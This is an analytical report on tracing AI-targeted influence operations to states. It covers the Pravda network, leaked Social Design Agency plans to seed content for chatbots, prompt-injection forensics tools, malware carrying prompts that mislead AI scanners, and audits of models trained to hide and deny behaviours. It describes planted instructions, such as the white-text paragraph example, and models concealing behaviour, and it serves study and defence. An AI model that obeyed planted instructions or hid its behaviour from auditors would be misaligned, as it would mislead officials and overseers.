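The second part of VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) concerns TigerWeb, a company whose office is in Simferopol. Its website advertises work for restaurants, sports clubs and medical firms and doesn't mention news portals. But the address of one page, about the company's services in Luhansk, contains "lugansk-news.ru", the name of one of the town sites. VIGINUM regards the company's role in creating and running the network as established.

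Its evidence about the Russian state is much thinner. Shevchenko worked from March 2015 to March 2016 as a project manager at Krymtekhnologii, a firm under the information ministry of Crimea's Russian-installed government. He may have worked on the portal the firm built to celebrate the annexation. In 2020 he came second in a regional competition for web developers, where the information minister handed out the prizes. DFRLab found that TigerWeb still had clients connected with the Crimean authorities, and that Russia's communications regulator had approved the social media pages of crimea-news.com.

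All of this fits Shevchenko working for the state, but it also fits him being an ambitious web developer in Crimea who approves of the annexation. Government bodies and their contractors are natural customers in a small regional market. He had left the state firm seven years before the first Pravda sites appeared, and a regulator's approval shows that officials tolerated his pages but doesn't show that they ordered them. The advertising codes suggest he was also trying to make money, at least in the early years.

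VIGINUM found some overlap with operations that have firmer state connections. In late 2023, 304 automated X accounts from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, shared six links to Pravda articles, though their operators could have done so without TigerWeb's involvement. The Pravda sites also shared technical features with Inforos, a group of websites that the American government says Russian military intelligence (the GRU) controls. Both networks grew quickly until the end of 2013, almost stopped creating sites, and began again around the end of 2018. VIGINUM thought Shevchenko's job at Krymtekhnologii and the launch of TigerWeb might explain his pause, but the job accounts for only one of the five years.

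VIGINUM concluded that TigerWeb might be a contractor for a client "whose identity is not known at this stage". It still classed the network as foreign digital interference, because that label required a foreign actor and a hostile aim, not proof of an order from Moscow.

The European Union went further in July 2025 and sanctioned Shevchenko and TigerWeb. The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2642 concerning restrictive measures* (2025) holds him responsible for policies "attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation" because he founded the company and it runs sites with pro-Russian content. It mentions no contract, payment or instruction. By contrast, its entry for the GRU officer Aleksey Shavrov states that he told an associate which messages to spread and paid for the articles. The Council may have secret evidence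 about Shevchenko, but its published reasons identify him as the operator without showing that the Russian state sponsored him. *Russian hybrid threats* (2025), the announcement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), adds nothing on this point.

The network kept operating despite the sanctions. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) describes it as one way banned Russian media still reached readers abroad in April 2026.

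### Who wrote the claim

Identifying who owns a Pravda site does not identify who wrote a claim on it, because the sites copy everything they publish. VIGINUM could list the French site's sources because each article names them at the bottom. Some were small Telegram channels, including one with 474 subscribers that had opened two months before the site did.

On 31 August 2023 a new YouTube channel posted a video of French "patriots" declaring their support for Vladimir Putin. Fewer than 800 people watched it, but several pro-Russian Telegram channels reposted it, and pravda-fr.com copied one of their posts. The stunt resembled fake rallies that the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, had traced to a Russian intelligence service. If that service was also behind the video, it got its story onto pravda-fr.com without needing to contact TigerWeb.

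A third state could do the same in the border crisis by opening a Telegram channel that sounds loyal to the neighbour, waiting for an automated network to start copying it, and then posting reassuring articles about the exercise. Investigators would blame the neighbour if they stopped at the website. They would need to trace the article back to the channel and then get Telegram or an intelligence service to identify the channel's owner.

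### The Social Design Agency files

Public websites could not show who, if anyone, employed TigerWeb, but internal papers supplied that kind of evidence for the Social Design Agency, a larger company in Moscow. In the spring of 2026 reporters obtained several dozen of the agency's files, including project plans and screenshots of office chats. Baker and Bengani (2026), in the Bloomberg News investigation *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show*, reviewed 73 files dating from May 2023 to April 2026. Like the KGB file on Hanssen, these files are valuable because they come from the side that gave the orders, though a defector may not have supplied them. The Armenian outlet Fact Investigation Platform, which first reported the leak in *Kremlin hybrid campaigns against Armenia and European countries*, thinks a hacker most likely took them.

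An anonymous hacker could mix forgeries with real papers, and most of the files do not carry the company's logo. European officials and researchers told Bloomberg they thought the files were genuine, partly because some of the proposals resembled agency papers that came out in 2024. That resemblance has limited value as evidence because a forger could have copied the style of the earlier papers.

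Baker and Bengani also tested the files in a way that does not depend on style. Screenshots of the company's publishing software listed 42 websites. Old records from the domain name system, which translates web addresses into server addresses, confirmed that all 42 had existed. Almost all had used the same Russian server address, which also appears in the files. A forger would have needed to know about this obscure group of sites and the server they shared. The match is good evidence for the screenshots, but weaker evidence for the chats.

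The plans state an intention to influence AI systems, an intention investigators could only infer from the Pravda sites. One document, dated 15 January 2026, concerns a collection of reference pages for Germany. Its monthly targets are to edit 100 articles aimed at search engines and to "train" six AI platforms with them. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes a related file, "Projects 2026", which lists eight projects and says some are partly under way.

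| Project | What the files describe | What reporters found online |
|---|---|---|
| Reference site for Armenia | A copy of Wikipedia with altered pages, hosted in Turkey, reaching 5,000 visitors a day within three months | Three Wikipedia-style sites from January 2026, which their host suspended on 9 June |
| Knowledge base for Germany | Servers running and over 200,000 pages in a database | No site that they could name |
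| Think tank | An English site already open, with German, French and Spanish versions to follow | The "World Center for Strategic Studies", whose domain dates from 30 March 2026 |
| Tracker of public figures | Daily monitoring of 100 French opposition politicians and other opinion leaders | Similar trackers for Britain and Germany |

The German project has the most direct reference to AI training but the weakest public evidence. osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections* relays a report by the German news site T-Online that the agency was developing a Russia-friendly copy of Wikipedia. The BfV said it knew of the leak and was still assessing it. A page in a database may not be on the web, and a chatbot cannot retrieve it until someone publishes it.

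The Armenian sites existed, but the evidence connecting them to the agency is circumstantial. The proposal is dated 14 April, three months after the domains were registered, so it may describe work that had already begun or a separate project. One of the three sites, spyurk.cyou, used a hosting company with an office in Turkey, as the proposal recommended. Websites run by SNG-Media, a group that a leaked brochure links to the agency, credited pictures to spyurk.cyou even though they were available on Wikipedia or from photo libraries. This evidence makes a connection likely, and a payment from the agency to the hosting company would confirm it.

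One article on the think-tank site summarised a paper presented at the French Institute of International Relations and concluded that Europe faced a political and economic crisis. The original paper contained no such conclusion. An AI adviser asked about European energy policy might retrieve the summary and attribute the conclusion to a respected institute.

### Evidence of orders from the Kremlin

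The chats link the company to named officials. A user called "Kristin Kiler", whom colleagues address as Sofia, discusses funding and asks the agency's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, for explanations. A leaked spreadsheet identifies her as Sofia Zakharova, an official in the Russian presidential administration. In July 2024 she wrote that they were "still waiting for the go-ahead from SVK". Those are the initials of Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff.

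*Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax*, from the American-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, reports that Kremlin staff and agency employees used the same internal chat platform. A sympathiser would have no reason to be on it, or to wait for a senior official's approval. The chats are also consistent with a September 2024 court filing in which the US government accused the agency of working under the "direction and control" of the Russian presidential administration.

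But it is unclear from the message about SVK what he was being asked to approve, and the message predates the German plan by about 18 months. Laine and colleagues also warn that many files have no clear author, so a plan could have come from the agency, the administration or somewhere else. The evidence that the Kremlin supervised the company is therefore stronger than the evidence that it ordered the reference sites.

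Even when the state is clear, the responsible agency may not be. The leaked Social Design Agency files include progress reports on fake stories from an operation that researchers call Storm-1516. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 of the operation's campaigns against Armenia and cites Microsoft's view that the operation probably grew out of the Internet Research Agency, a defunct Russian troll farm. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* argues that the files show coordination with the presidential administration and perhaps the GRU. A company that counts a fake story's views may have produced the story or may only be reporting on it for a client.

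Those reports also need some scepticism, because a contractor has an obvious reason to impress the officials who pay it. RFE/RL could not verify the 86 million views that one report credits to a false story about President Zelenskyy buying a flat in Dubai. The German plan's claim of 200,000 pages needs the same scepticism, as does its promise to "train" six AI platforms a month, which no outsider has shown the company could do.

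The agency also planned operations that would mislead investigators. One paper proposes vandalising a statue of Charles de Gaulle in Paris and expects the police to catch the vandals, so it requires people who are certain they are working for a Ukrainian charity. Like the woman at NATO who thought she was helping Denmark, they could have confessed truthfully and named the wrong sponsor. A freelance writer whom the agency hired through a front organisation to write web articles could have done the same.

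### How often chatbots repeat the material

Knowing who published a page does not show that the page affected any chatbot's answers. The best-known test of this effect is an audit from early 2025 by NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites. According to ITC.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The chatbots repeated the false story in 33.55 per cent of their responses, declined to answer in 18.22 per cent, and answered without repeating it in the remaining 48 per cent or so.

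NewsGuard asked only about stories chosen because the network had spread them, so the figure of a third does not apply to chatbot answers in general. If one in 200 of an official's questions touched on such a story, and the adviser repeated the falsehood a third of the time, about one answer in 600 would contain it. The figure also does not show how the stories reached the chatbots. The network copies Russian news agencies and Telegram channels, so a chatbot could have learned the same story from the original. A link to a Pravda page in the answer would be better evidence that the story came through the network, and a change in the answer after someone blocked the page would be stronger evidence still.

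*Experiment* (2025), by the Latvian investigative newsroom Re:Baltica, examined which sources chatbots refer to. The reporters put four questions containing Kremlin propaganda to the free versions of five chatbots, in Latvian and Russian. Four of the five referred to Kremlin propaganda sources. Grok did so most often, and Gemini was the most neutral. With only four questions, one or two unlucky searches could change the ranking. A reference to a Kremlin source also doesn't mean the answer was false, because a chatbot may cite a page to reject its claim.

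A more recent test was more encouraging. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard researchers to develop 30 questions from false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed. All the stories had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. NPR judged that the chatbots did surprisingly well, but it found more reason for caution about the AI summaries at the top of some search engines' results.

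The two NewsGuard tests used different questions, so comparing them can't reliably show whether models improved between 2025 and 2026, though newer models are probably better at judging sources. The 2025 audit tested stories that one network had spread over almost three years, while NPR's questions covered three countries and only recent stories. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the old and new systems on the same day.

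None of these tests resembles the border crisis very closely. Each asked about claims that researchers already knew to be false, so a chatbot with web access may have been able to find a correction. Nobody would have published a correction of mostly accurate articles about the neighbour's past exercises. The tests also counted false statements, whereas a slanted adviser could move its estimate from 40 to 10 per cent without saying anything false. On the other hand, questions built around a false story give the chatbot more chances to fail than an official's ordinary question would.

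### Deliberate targeting or a lack of better sources

NewsGuard believes the Pravda network is aimed at AI and tries to get as much false pro-Russian material as possible into training data and live searches, according to heise online's *Poisoning training data*. The network's low readership is the best argument for this. VIGINUM counted 152,464 articles on the five Pravda sites in under three months of 2023. The sites averaged about 31,000 visits each in November that year. If they kept publishing at the same rate, each article attracted roughly three visits, which is very few if the intended audience was human.

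However, the operators can afford a poor return because software copies and translates the articles, so an extra thousand cost almost nothing. Shevchenko was building such sites in 2013, long before officials could consult a chatbot. VIGINUM described the sites as aimed at readers and search engines, and DFRLab adds that they help Russian media get around sanctions. The leaked plans to "train" AI platforms don't show what TigerWeb intended, because they come from a different company.

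The competing explanation is that chatbots repeat this material mainly because of data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search retrieves whatever else exists. If this is the main cause, failures should cluster in obscure subjects and small languages, and should become rarer once somebody publishes a good article. VIGINUM's search results fit this, since the French site did well only on unusual queries. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, told Bloomberg that it may be possible to protect English-language chatbots, but that developers may have too few specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulative sources out of the training data.

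Both explanations can be true, because a publisher can look for data voids and fill them on purpose. By early 2025 the Pravda network had 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions, and it published in languages such as Welsh, Basque and Galician. The network may have been looking for subjects with little competition, or it may have added languages simply because translation is free. A developer does not need to know which, because blocking the network or publishing better articles would help in either case. An investigator does need to know, because a state that happened to publish the only page on a subject has not necessarily attacked anyone's adviser.

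The technique does not identify the state, either. *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) reports that an Israel-funded think tank publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to pick up. In the border crisis, the adviser might have relied on a page from a network friendly to the neighbour only because nobody else had written about the exercise. A script might have copied that page from a local news agency two years earlier. Investigators who found the page might wrongly conclude that the neighbour had planned the deception.

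## Tracing an injected prompt to a state

A seeded page has to stay public to work, but an injected prompt can sit in a file that only one ministry receives, where outsiders cannot study it. The attacker may also need it to work only once. Investigators first have to find the text that steered the model, and computer scientists have built fairly good tools for that. Investigators then have to find out who wrote the text, which they cannot do with those tools.

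### A forwarded document

Suppose that during the border crisis a contact at a research institute sends a diplomat a 40-page report on the neighbour's past exercises. The diplomat forwards it to the assessments office, where an official uploads it and asks the adviser to summarise it and estimate the chance of an attack. On page 31 somebody has added, in white text on a white background, an instruction for any AI system that reads the report to treat the exercise as routine. The official cannot see the instruction, but the software that extracts the text for the model copies it. The adviser puts the chance of an attack at 10 per cent.

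Whether anyone can reconstruct this a month later depends on what the ministry kept.

| Record | What it can show | What investigators lose without it |
|---|---|---|
| The full prompt: the official's question and the adviser's standing instructions | Whether the slant came from the ministry's own wording | The ability to run the same request again |
| The document's text as the model received it | Words that a human reader of the file would miss | Proof that the model read the hidden paragraph |
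| Retrieved passages, with addresses and times | Whether a web page contained the instruction instead | Any page that has since changed or gone offline |
| Tool calls (searches, file operations, messages) and their results | What else the adviser did after reading the instruction | The later steps of the attack |
| The original file and every email that carried it | When the paragraph appeared, and who had the file before that | Everything before the official's upload |

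The file's history matters most for finding the author. If the institute's own copy lacks the paragraph, somebody added it later, perhaps the contact, the diplomat or a hacker with access to a mailbox. Forwarding an email usually drops the headers that list the servers it passed through, so investigators need the diplomat's mailbox as well as the official's. File properties such as the author's name and the date of the last edit also help, but anyone can change them.

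### Scoring passages by their effect

White text in one report is easy to find once somebody thinks to look for it. But an AI adviser may read hundreds of passages for a single answer, and the planted text may look like ordinary prose.

Asking the adviser which passages it relied on is an unreliable way to find an injected prompt. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tested this on long documents with inserted instructions to give a wrong answer. Only 21 to 25 per cent of the passages the model named contained those instructions. An attacker can also tell the model to cite other passages.

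Most of the better methods change what the model reads and measure how the probability of its answer changes. Suppose the adviser has a 5 per cent chance of giving the slanted answer without any planted text and an 85 per cent chance with it. Removing one passage at a time has the same weakness as removing one training document. If the attacker hid the instruction twice and either copy is enough, removing one leaves the chance at 85 per cent, so both copies look harmless. Showing the model each passage alone would expose both, but that test fails if the attacker split the instruction, so that one passage tells the model to adopt the figure in the annex and the annex supplies the figure.

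Shapley values, which come from game theory, cover both cases. They measure how much a passage raises the probability of the answer when the model receives the passages one at a time, averaged over every possible order:

φ(Tᵢ) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(R ∪ {Tᵢ}) − v(R) ]

Here Tᵢ is the passage, n is the number of passages, and the sum runs over every set R of the other passages. The value v(R) is the probability that the model gives the answer when it reads only R. Each planted passage scores 40 whether the attacker duplicated the instruction or split it, because in both cases the passage adds 80 percentage points in one order and nothing in the other.

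With 200 passages, there are too many orders to try, and even a sample takes a long time. TracLLM therefore scores groups of passages. To find the five most influential passages, it might start with ten groups of 20, keep the five groups with the highest scores, cut each in half and score the halves. It repeats this until only single passages remain. It also averages only the largest fifth or so of a group's contributions. Otherwise, half of a split instruction would score poorly because it contributes little in orders where the other half has not yet appeared.

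In the tests with inserted instructions, 94 to 98 per cent of the passages TracLLM picked were malicious, and it found 77 to 84 per cent of all the malicious passages. It could not find them all, because it picked only five passages and an instruction could run over into a neighbouring one. When the researchers planted false documents in a knowledge base, 78 to 89 per cent of its picks were malicious. A search took about one and a half to eleven minutes. Showing the model each passage alone took about five seconds and did almost as well on the inserted instructions, because each copy was enough by itself.

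A faster method uses attention weights, which a language model calculates anyway as it writes. Each weight determines how much an earlier token contributes to the next step. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) scores a passage by the weights its tokens receive when the model writes the answer. Most tokens in a passage carry little useful information, so AttnTrace averages only the five highest weights. The weights must also add up to one, so ten planted passages that together receive 0.6 may get only 0.06 each. To make such passages stand out, AttnTrace repeats the calculation 30 times, each time with a random 40 per cent of the passages.

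On the same tests, 96 to 99 per cent of AttnTrace's picks were right for inserted instructions and 89 to 96 per cent for false documents. A search took 6 to 44 seconds. When two passages had to work together, AttnTrace found nearly all of the malicious passages, but only about 40 per cent of its picks were malicious because it always picked five passages and there were usually only two to find.

Companies such as OpenAI do not give users access to their models' attention weights, so the researchers ran the same text and answer through a small open model, Llama 3.1. Removing the five passages it identified cut the success rate of one attack on GPT-5 from 60 per cent to zero. A ministry could therefore trace an injected prompt without the developer's help if it had kept the text.

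### Starting from a bad answer

TracLLM and AttnTrace both need someone to point out the bad answer first. In the tests, this was a false fact that the researchers had chosen. A low estimate of the chance of invasion is harder to recognise as bad, and even an invasion would not prove it wrong, because events with a 10 per cent chance do happen.

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *PIShield* that tracing normally comes after detection. Their detector examines the model's internal state after the model reads a document and estimates whether the document contains an instruction, so nobody has to judge the model's answer. On average it raised a false alarm on 0.5 per cent of clean documents and missed 1.4 per cent of attacks. If a ministry's adviser read 10,000 documents a day and one contained an injected prompt, staff would have to check about 50 false alarms to find it, which is tolerable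 for such a serious threat. But because the detector looks for instructions, it would probably not flag a report that contained only slanted history.

A retrieved passage, like a training document, can influence an answer for good reasons. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that flags an AI agent's actions as suspicious when outside material strongly influences them. In its main example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and her account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. In all 24 such cases, the same transfer got a more suspicious score when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than sending the money to someone the user had not chosen. Investigators therefore still have to read the top-ranked passages and judge which ones somebody planted.

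### Advisers that take actions

Some AI advisers also work as agents that can search databases, open files and send messages. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that traces attacks on such systems, starting from a suspicious action such as a deleted file. The program finds the user request that came before the action and links each action after that request to the information that prompted it. It then compares these actions with what the request allowed and traces the unauthorised ones back to the web page or email where they began.

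The researchers hid 600 records of successful attacks among 9,000 ordinary tool calls. In 94 per cent of cases, AgentTracer found the exact log entry where the malicious text came in. About 94 per cent of the steps in its reconstructions belonged to the attack. Most errors arose when the language model reading the logs misinterpreted the agent's recorded reasoning, or when an agent strayed from its task without any attack. The method needs that recorded reasoning and assumes that nobody has altered the logs. It also traces only attacks that cause a tool call. An adviser that only writes "10 per cent" in a summary makes no tool call, so AgentTracer could not trace the hidden paragraph.

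*Backtracking Agent Applications Security Incidents* (Cai, Kim and Liu, 2026) discusses an example closer to the border crisis, in which an application that writes research reports gave false information when a user asked whether Nvidia's share price was going up. The analyst had three possible explanations: the model had made something up, somebody had manipulated the web pages it read, or somebody had poisoned its knowledge base. The analyst could rule out the first two from the logs. But the logs did not record which part of the program had read which file, so the false material might have entered at any of 1,518 places in the code.

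The researchers' tool, Origin, sorts the code by the kind of source it reads, so the analyst can look only at the parts that read the knowledge base. In all eight incidents, across five applications, Origin led to the right place in the code. If the application logged the file it loaded at that point, the analyst can name the poisoned document. Otherwise, the developers learn only where to add logging before the next attack. Origin works only on applications that follow a fixed sequence of steps, not on agents that choose their next step.

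Even detailed logs may lack the link an investigator needs. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) used records from a simulated bank in which AI agents cited their sources by short labels such as "in-3". They asked two language models to act as investigators and identify the document an agent had cited. In 28 cases, this was impossible to establish without the table that matched labels to documents, which the researchers had withheld. One of the models, Anthropic's Sonnet, still named a document in 26 of those cases and guessed correctly in 22. Both models gave more answers that the evidence supported once they had the table. A government that accused a foreign institute on the basis of such a guess might be right but unable to prove it.

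Running the request again with and without the suspect text does not always show whether the text made the agent misbehave. In the one case Yun's team found suitable for this test, the agent did not misbehave in two attempts without the text or in two attempts with it. Investigators may need dozens of runs before they can say that a passage caused anything.

### Two injected prompts tied to states

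Security companies have linked at least two injected prompts to states. The first, described earlier, is the fake request about a nuclear weapon. The Slovak company ESET reported in August 2026 that the malicious script containing this request came from UAC-0099, a "Russia-aligned" group that had used the script against a target in Ukraine.

ESET attributed the script to UAC-0099 because it downloaded MATCHBOIL, a program that installs other malware and that ESET says only this group uses. Ukraine's computer emergency response team had already described the same chain of programs in July.

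The link from the group to the Russian state is less direct. Markovic writes that researchers had seen UAC-0099 break into networks and pass the targets to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to the GRU. This is good evidence that the two groups work together, but UAC-0099 could be a GRU unit, a contractor or a gang that sells access. Markovic calls its members "Russian state hackers", which goes further than ESET's "Russia-aligned".

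The fake request is almost no help in identifying who wrote it. It is a short comment in plain English with a missing article. Russian has no articles, so a Russian speaker might easily leave one out, but so might a Polish or Chinese speaker, or anyone pretending to be Russian. ESET does not use the wording as evidence of authorship. It also lists several other pieces of malware with text meant to confuse AI scanners, so the idea is not unique to UAC-0099.

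The second case is macOS.Gaslight, a program that steals passwords and browser data from Apple computers. *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026), by the security company SentinelOne's research arm, SentinelLABS, reports that the program contains 38 fake error messages designed to make an AI analysis tool give up. SentinelLABS links the program with high confidence to a group of attacks aligned with North Korea.

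The published evidence for this comes from Apple's built-in malware scanner, XProtect. It assigns the program to a malware family that SentinelLABS associates with North Korea, and a related file matches a second family that SentinelLABS also associates with North Korea. But Apple's rule for macOS.Gaslight only checks the file's hash, so a match shows that Apple had classified this exact file, not that it shares code with the others. Apple may have had good reasons for the classification, but the rule does not include them. Infosecurity Magazine writes that XProtect "partly" made the attribution possible, so SentinelLABS may have other evidence it has not published.

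The operators had also protected the access token for the automated Telegram account through which they controlled the program. The token was the most promising lead to the operators, because anyone who obtained it could have looked up the account's chat history and their commands. They supplied it only when the program ran, and the program removed it from its own error messages.

In both cases the malware that carried the prompt pointed to the attackers, and the prompt's wording added little evidence. Neither company reports that the prompt fooled an AI tool. The prompts were also aimed at tools that analyse malware, not at an official's adviser. The report in the border crisis is harder to trace because it is an ordinary document with one extra paragraph and contains no malware for investigators to compare with earlier attacks.

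### The Alibaba Cloud prompts

An injected prompt may be easier to trace when it comes directly from somebody's server. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes such a case from December. A developer was using the Chinese company's official command-line tool through an AI agent. After about an hour, some of his requests returned a long block of English text instead of the normal answer. The text contained a request for his login name, his internet address and the agent's instructions, none of which his original requests required.

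The developer first checked whether someone was impersonating Alibaba Cloud. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, a digital proof of identity, and found it valid for the company's own domain. He also confirmed that his computer had no extra certificate that would let someone intercept and rewrite the traffic. The server returned the text only when a request included the official tool's exact identifying string.

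These checks were strong evidence that the text came from Alibaba Cloud's systems, though one other user could not reproduce the result. They could not show who had put it there, since a hacker or a rogue employee inside the company could have produced the same response. That became clear when the company said publicly that it had sent the prompts to counter suspected automated abuse and would stop sending them.

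Part of the company's explanation remains unclear, because it blamed a high rate of requests but the developer could trigger the prompt with just one. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the data or that the Chinese government was involved. Without the company's statement, however, a suspicious foreign government could easily have mistaken the security measure for state espionage. A state that had hidden a paragraph in a report would have no reason to offer such an explanation.

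### Why wording is weak evidence

People have recognisable writing styles. In 1964 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace published a study of the Federalist Papers, a series of American political essays. Historians disputed whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written twelve of them. Hamilton used the word "upon" about three times in every thousand words, while Madison hardly used it at all. This and other common words pointed to Madison as the author of all twelve.

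Mosteller and Wallace had only two candidates and plenty of writing by each. Injected prompts are usually much shorter than essays. A hidden 50-word paragraph by Hamilton would contain "upon" about 0.15 times on average, so most such paragraphs would not contain it at all. There may also be far more suspects. In 2012 Arvind Narayanan and colleagues tried to match anonymous blog posts to their authors among 100,000 blogs and picked the right one about a fifth of the time. This is far better than chance, but far too unreliable to justify accusing a state.

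Writers can also disguise their style. In a 2012 study, Michael Brennan, Sadia Afroz and Rachel Greenstadt asked untrained people to hide their own style or imitate the novelist Cormac McCarthy. Methods of identifying authors that worked well on normal writing did little better than guessing on these texts. An attacker today can ask a language model to rewrite the text, and its style then reveals more about the model than about the attacker. SentinelLABS thought one of the scripts inside macOS.Gaslight looked AI-generated because of its many emojis and very regular comments.

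An exact match between two prompts is better evidence than a similar style, but only while few people have seen the text. Once a prompt is public, anyone planning a false flag can paste it into a new document. Suppose investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain group planted an injected prompt, and then find that it matches one from the group's earlier attacks. If the earlier text was secret and the chance of anyone else using the same words was 1 in 1,000, the probability rises to 99.6 per cent. If a security company had published the text and the chance was 1 in 5, the probability rises only to about 56 per cent. Both figures assume that the group would certainly have reused its own text.

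Analysis of style might still show that several hidden paragraphs probably had the same author, or that one of a few named suspects is a poor match. The 40-page report gives investigators far more text to compare than a hidden paragraph does, but the report's author may have had nothing to do with the attack.

### Clues in what the prompt asks for

Investigators can learn more from an injected prompt's purpose than from its style. An attacker who wants to steal documents must get the adviser to send them somewhere, which gives investigators an address to trace, much as they traced the servers behind the Pravda sites. The Alibaba Cloud prompt included an address for the agent to contact. An attacker who only wants to lower an estimate doesn't need the adviser to send anything back, so the paragraph in the report contains no such address.

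The text may also show what its author knew. The fake messages in macOS.Gaslight imitate the format of the data that an AI analysis tool receives. If the hidden paragraph imitated the ministry's standing instructions just as closely, its author had probably seen them. Investigators could then list everyone who had access to the instructions, as they did in the searches for Ames and Montes. If somebody on that list had passed them to the neighbour, the ministry would have a compromised human source as well as a compromised adviser.

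## Where the two chains of evidence differ

A spy does the damage and deals with the sponsor. Once investigators have found him, they can question him and search his past for a handler, money and codes. They can get access to an AI adviser just as easily, since the ministry or its supplier has a copy, but only the operator who tampered with it dealt with the sponsor, and he is probably abroad.

| | Human source | Data poisoning | Seeded content | Prompt injection |
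|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing contact with the sponsor | Usually, for as long as the spying lasts | None once the developer has the data | None with the model, but someone must keep the pages online | None, unless the prompt makes the adviser send data out |
| Payment | Common, though some spy out of conviction | A domain purchase, or a bribe to a contractor | Hosting, staff and writers | Often none |
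| Knowledge of the sponsor's identity | Usually; wrong after a false-flag recruitment | None | None | None |
| What questioning can reveal | Handler, meetings, methods, other spies | At best the trigger, the behaviour or pieces of the planted text | At best the page | At best the hidden instruction |
| Durability of records | Files and bank records last for decades; conversations leave little | Good if the developer archived the data | Good, because outsiders can copy the pages | Depends on the ministry's logs |
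| Ease of imitation | Hard; someone must play a part for months or years | Easy | Easy for a page, hard for a network with a long history | Very easy once the text is public |
| People who know | The spy, the handler and some officers at headquarters | Possibly one or two | Often a whole company and its clients | Possibly one or two |

### Contact, payment and imitation

Ames had lunch with a Soviet diplomat more than a dozen times, and Montes decoded broadcasts from Havana for years, so investigators had many chances to connect them with their sponsors. A poisoner can stop work once the developer has collected the data, and a prompt injection may require only one email, so investigators who start a year later have nobody to follow. Seeding web pages requires continuing work because somebody has to keep them online, which helped investigators identify TigerWeb.

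Payments are also less useful for tracing tampering to a sponsor. A sponsor pays a spy for the harm he does, whereas a poisoner usually pays a company that sells domains or server space to anyone. Investigators can use that payment to identify the customer, but not his employer. It would be as useful as Ames's deposits only if the sponsor had recruited someone who handles the data.

Framing another state is also easier with text than with a person. Markus Wolf's service had to keep pretending to be Danish for as long as it used the woman at NATO, whereas copying a published prompt such as UAC-0099's takes almost no effort.

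### Questioning a spy and questioning a model

A spy's confession can lead investigators to people they had never heard of. In May 1950 FBI agents visited Klaus Fuchs in prison and showed him pictures of Harry Gold, a Philadelphia chemist, whom Fuchs recognised as his courier. Gold led the agents to David Greenglass, a soldier who had worked at the Los Alamos atomic laboratory, and Greenglass named his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg. A spy may also lie, refuse to talk or be wrong about the sponsor, but even one who has been deceived can describe the person he met and where.

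A model has no memory of who tampered with it. Training on planted text makes the model more likely to produce that text, but its parameters contain nothing about the author unless the text identifies him. If an official asks who altered it, the model may give a fluent answer, but that answer will be a guess. Seeded pages and injected prompts do not normally change the parameters, so after the conversation ends, the evidence is only in the logs. *Beware What You Autocomplete* similarly distinguishes systems that retrieve texts, where investigators can trace a bad answer to a poisoned entry, from models that only complete code, which leave no list of retrieved texts to check.

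*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how much questioning can reveal about a model's hidden behaviour. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them to deny it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what an attacker might want from a compromised adviser. Another language model questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. With ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which had the tested model continue many different pieces of text, raised this to 58 per cent. For the models hardest to question, the average across all the tools was only 22.2 per cent.

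Even a correct guess about which state a model favors could point to the wrong sponsor. The researchers had put the preference for Russia into the model themselves. If officials found the same preference in their own adviser, they would suspect Moscow, but a third state could have trained it in to discredit either the adviser or Russia.

Pressing a model for the truth can also produce false confessions. When Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted the models' internal calculations to encourage honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3 per cent. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, had more success with an add-on that makes a model describe what it has learned, which they trained on hundreds of models with known behaviours. With it, the questioner succeeded in 59 per cent of runs on the AuditBench models. On a model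 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, the add-on revealed 16 of 52 such habits but never the aim behind them. It also tended to report behaviours from its own training that the tested model did not have.

A model is no better at naming its own trigger. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked two poisoned models to name theirs, and both scored zero however many attempts they had. The researchers then trained poisoned models further, rewarding guesses that set off the bad behaviour. After this training, the models could reliably reconstruct the trigger, but in effect the models had learned to search for a phrase that worked.

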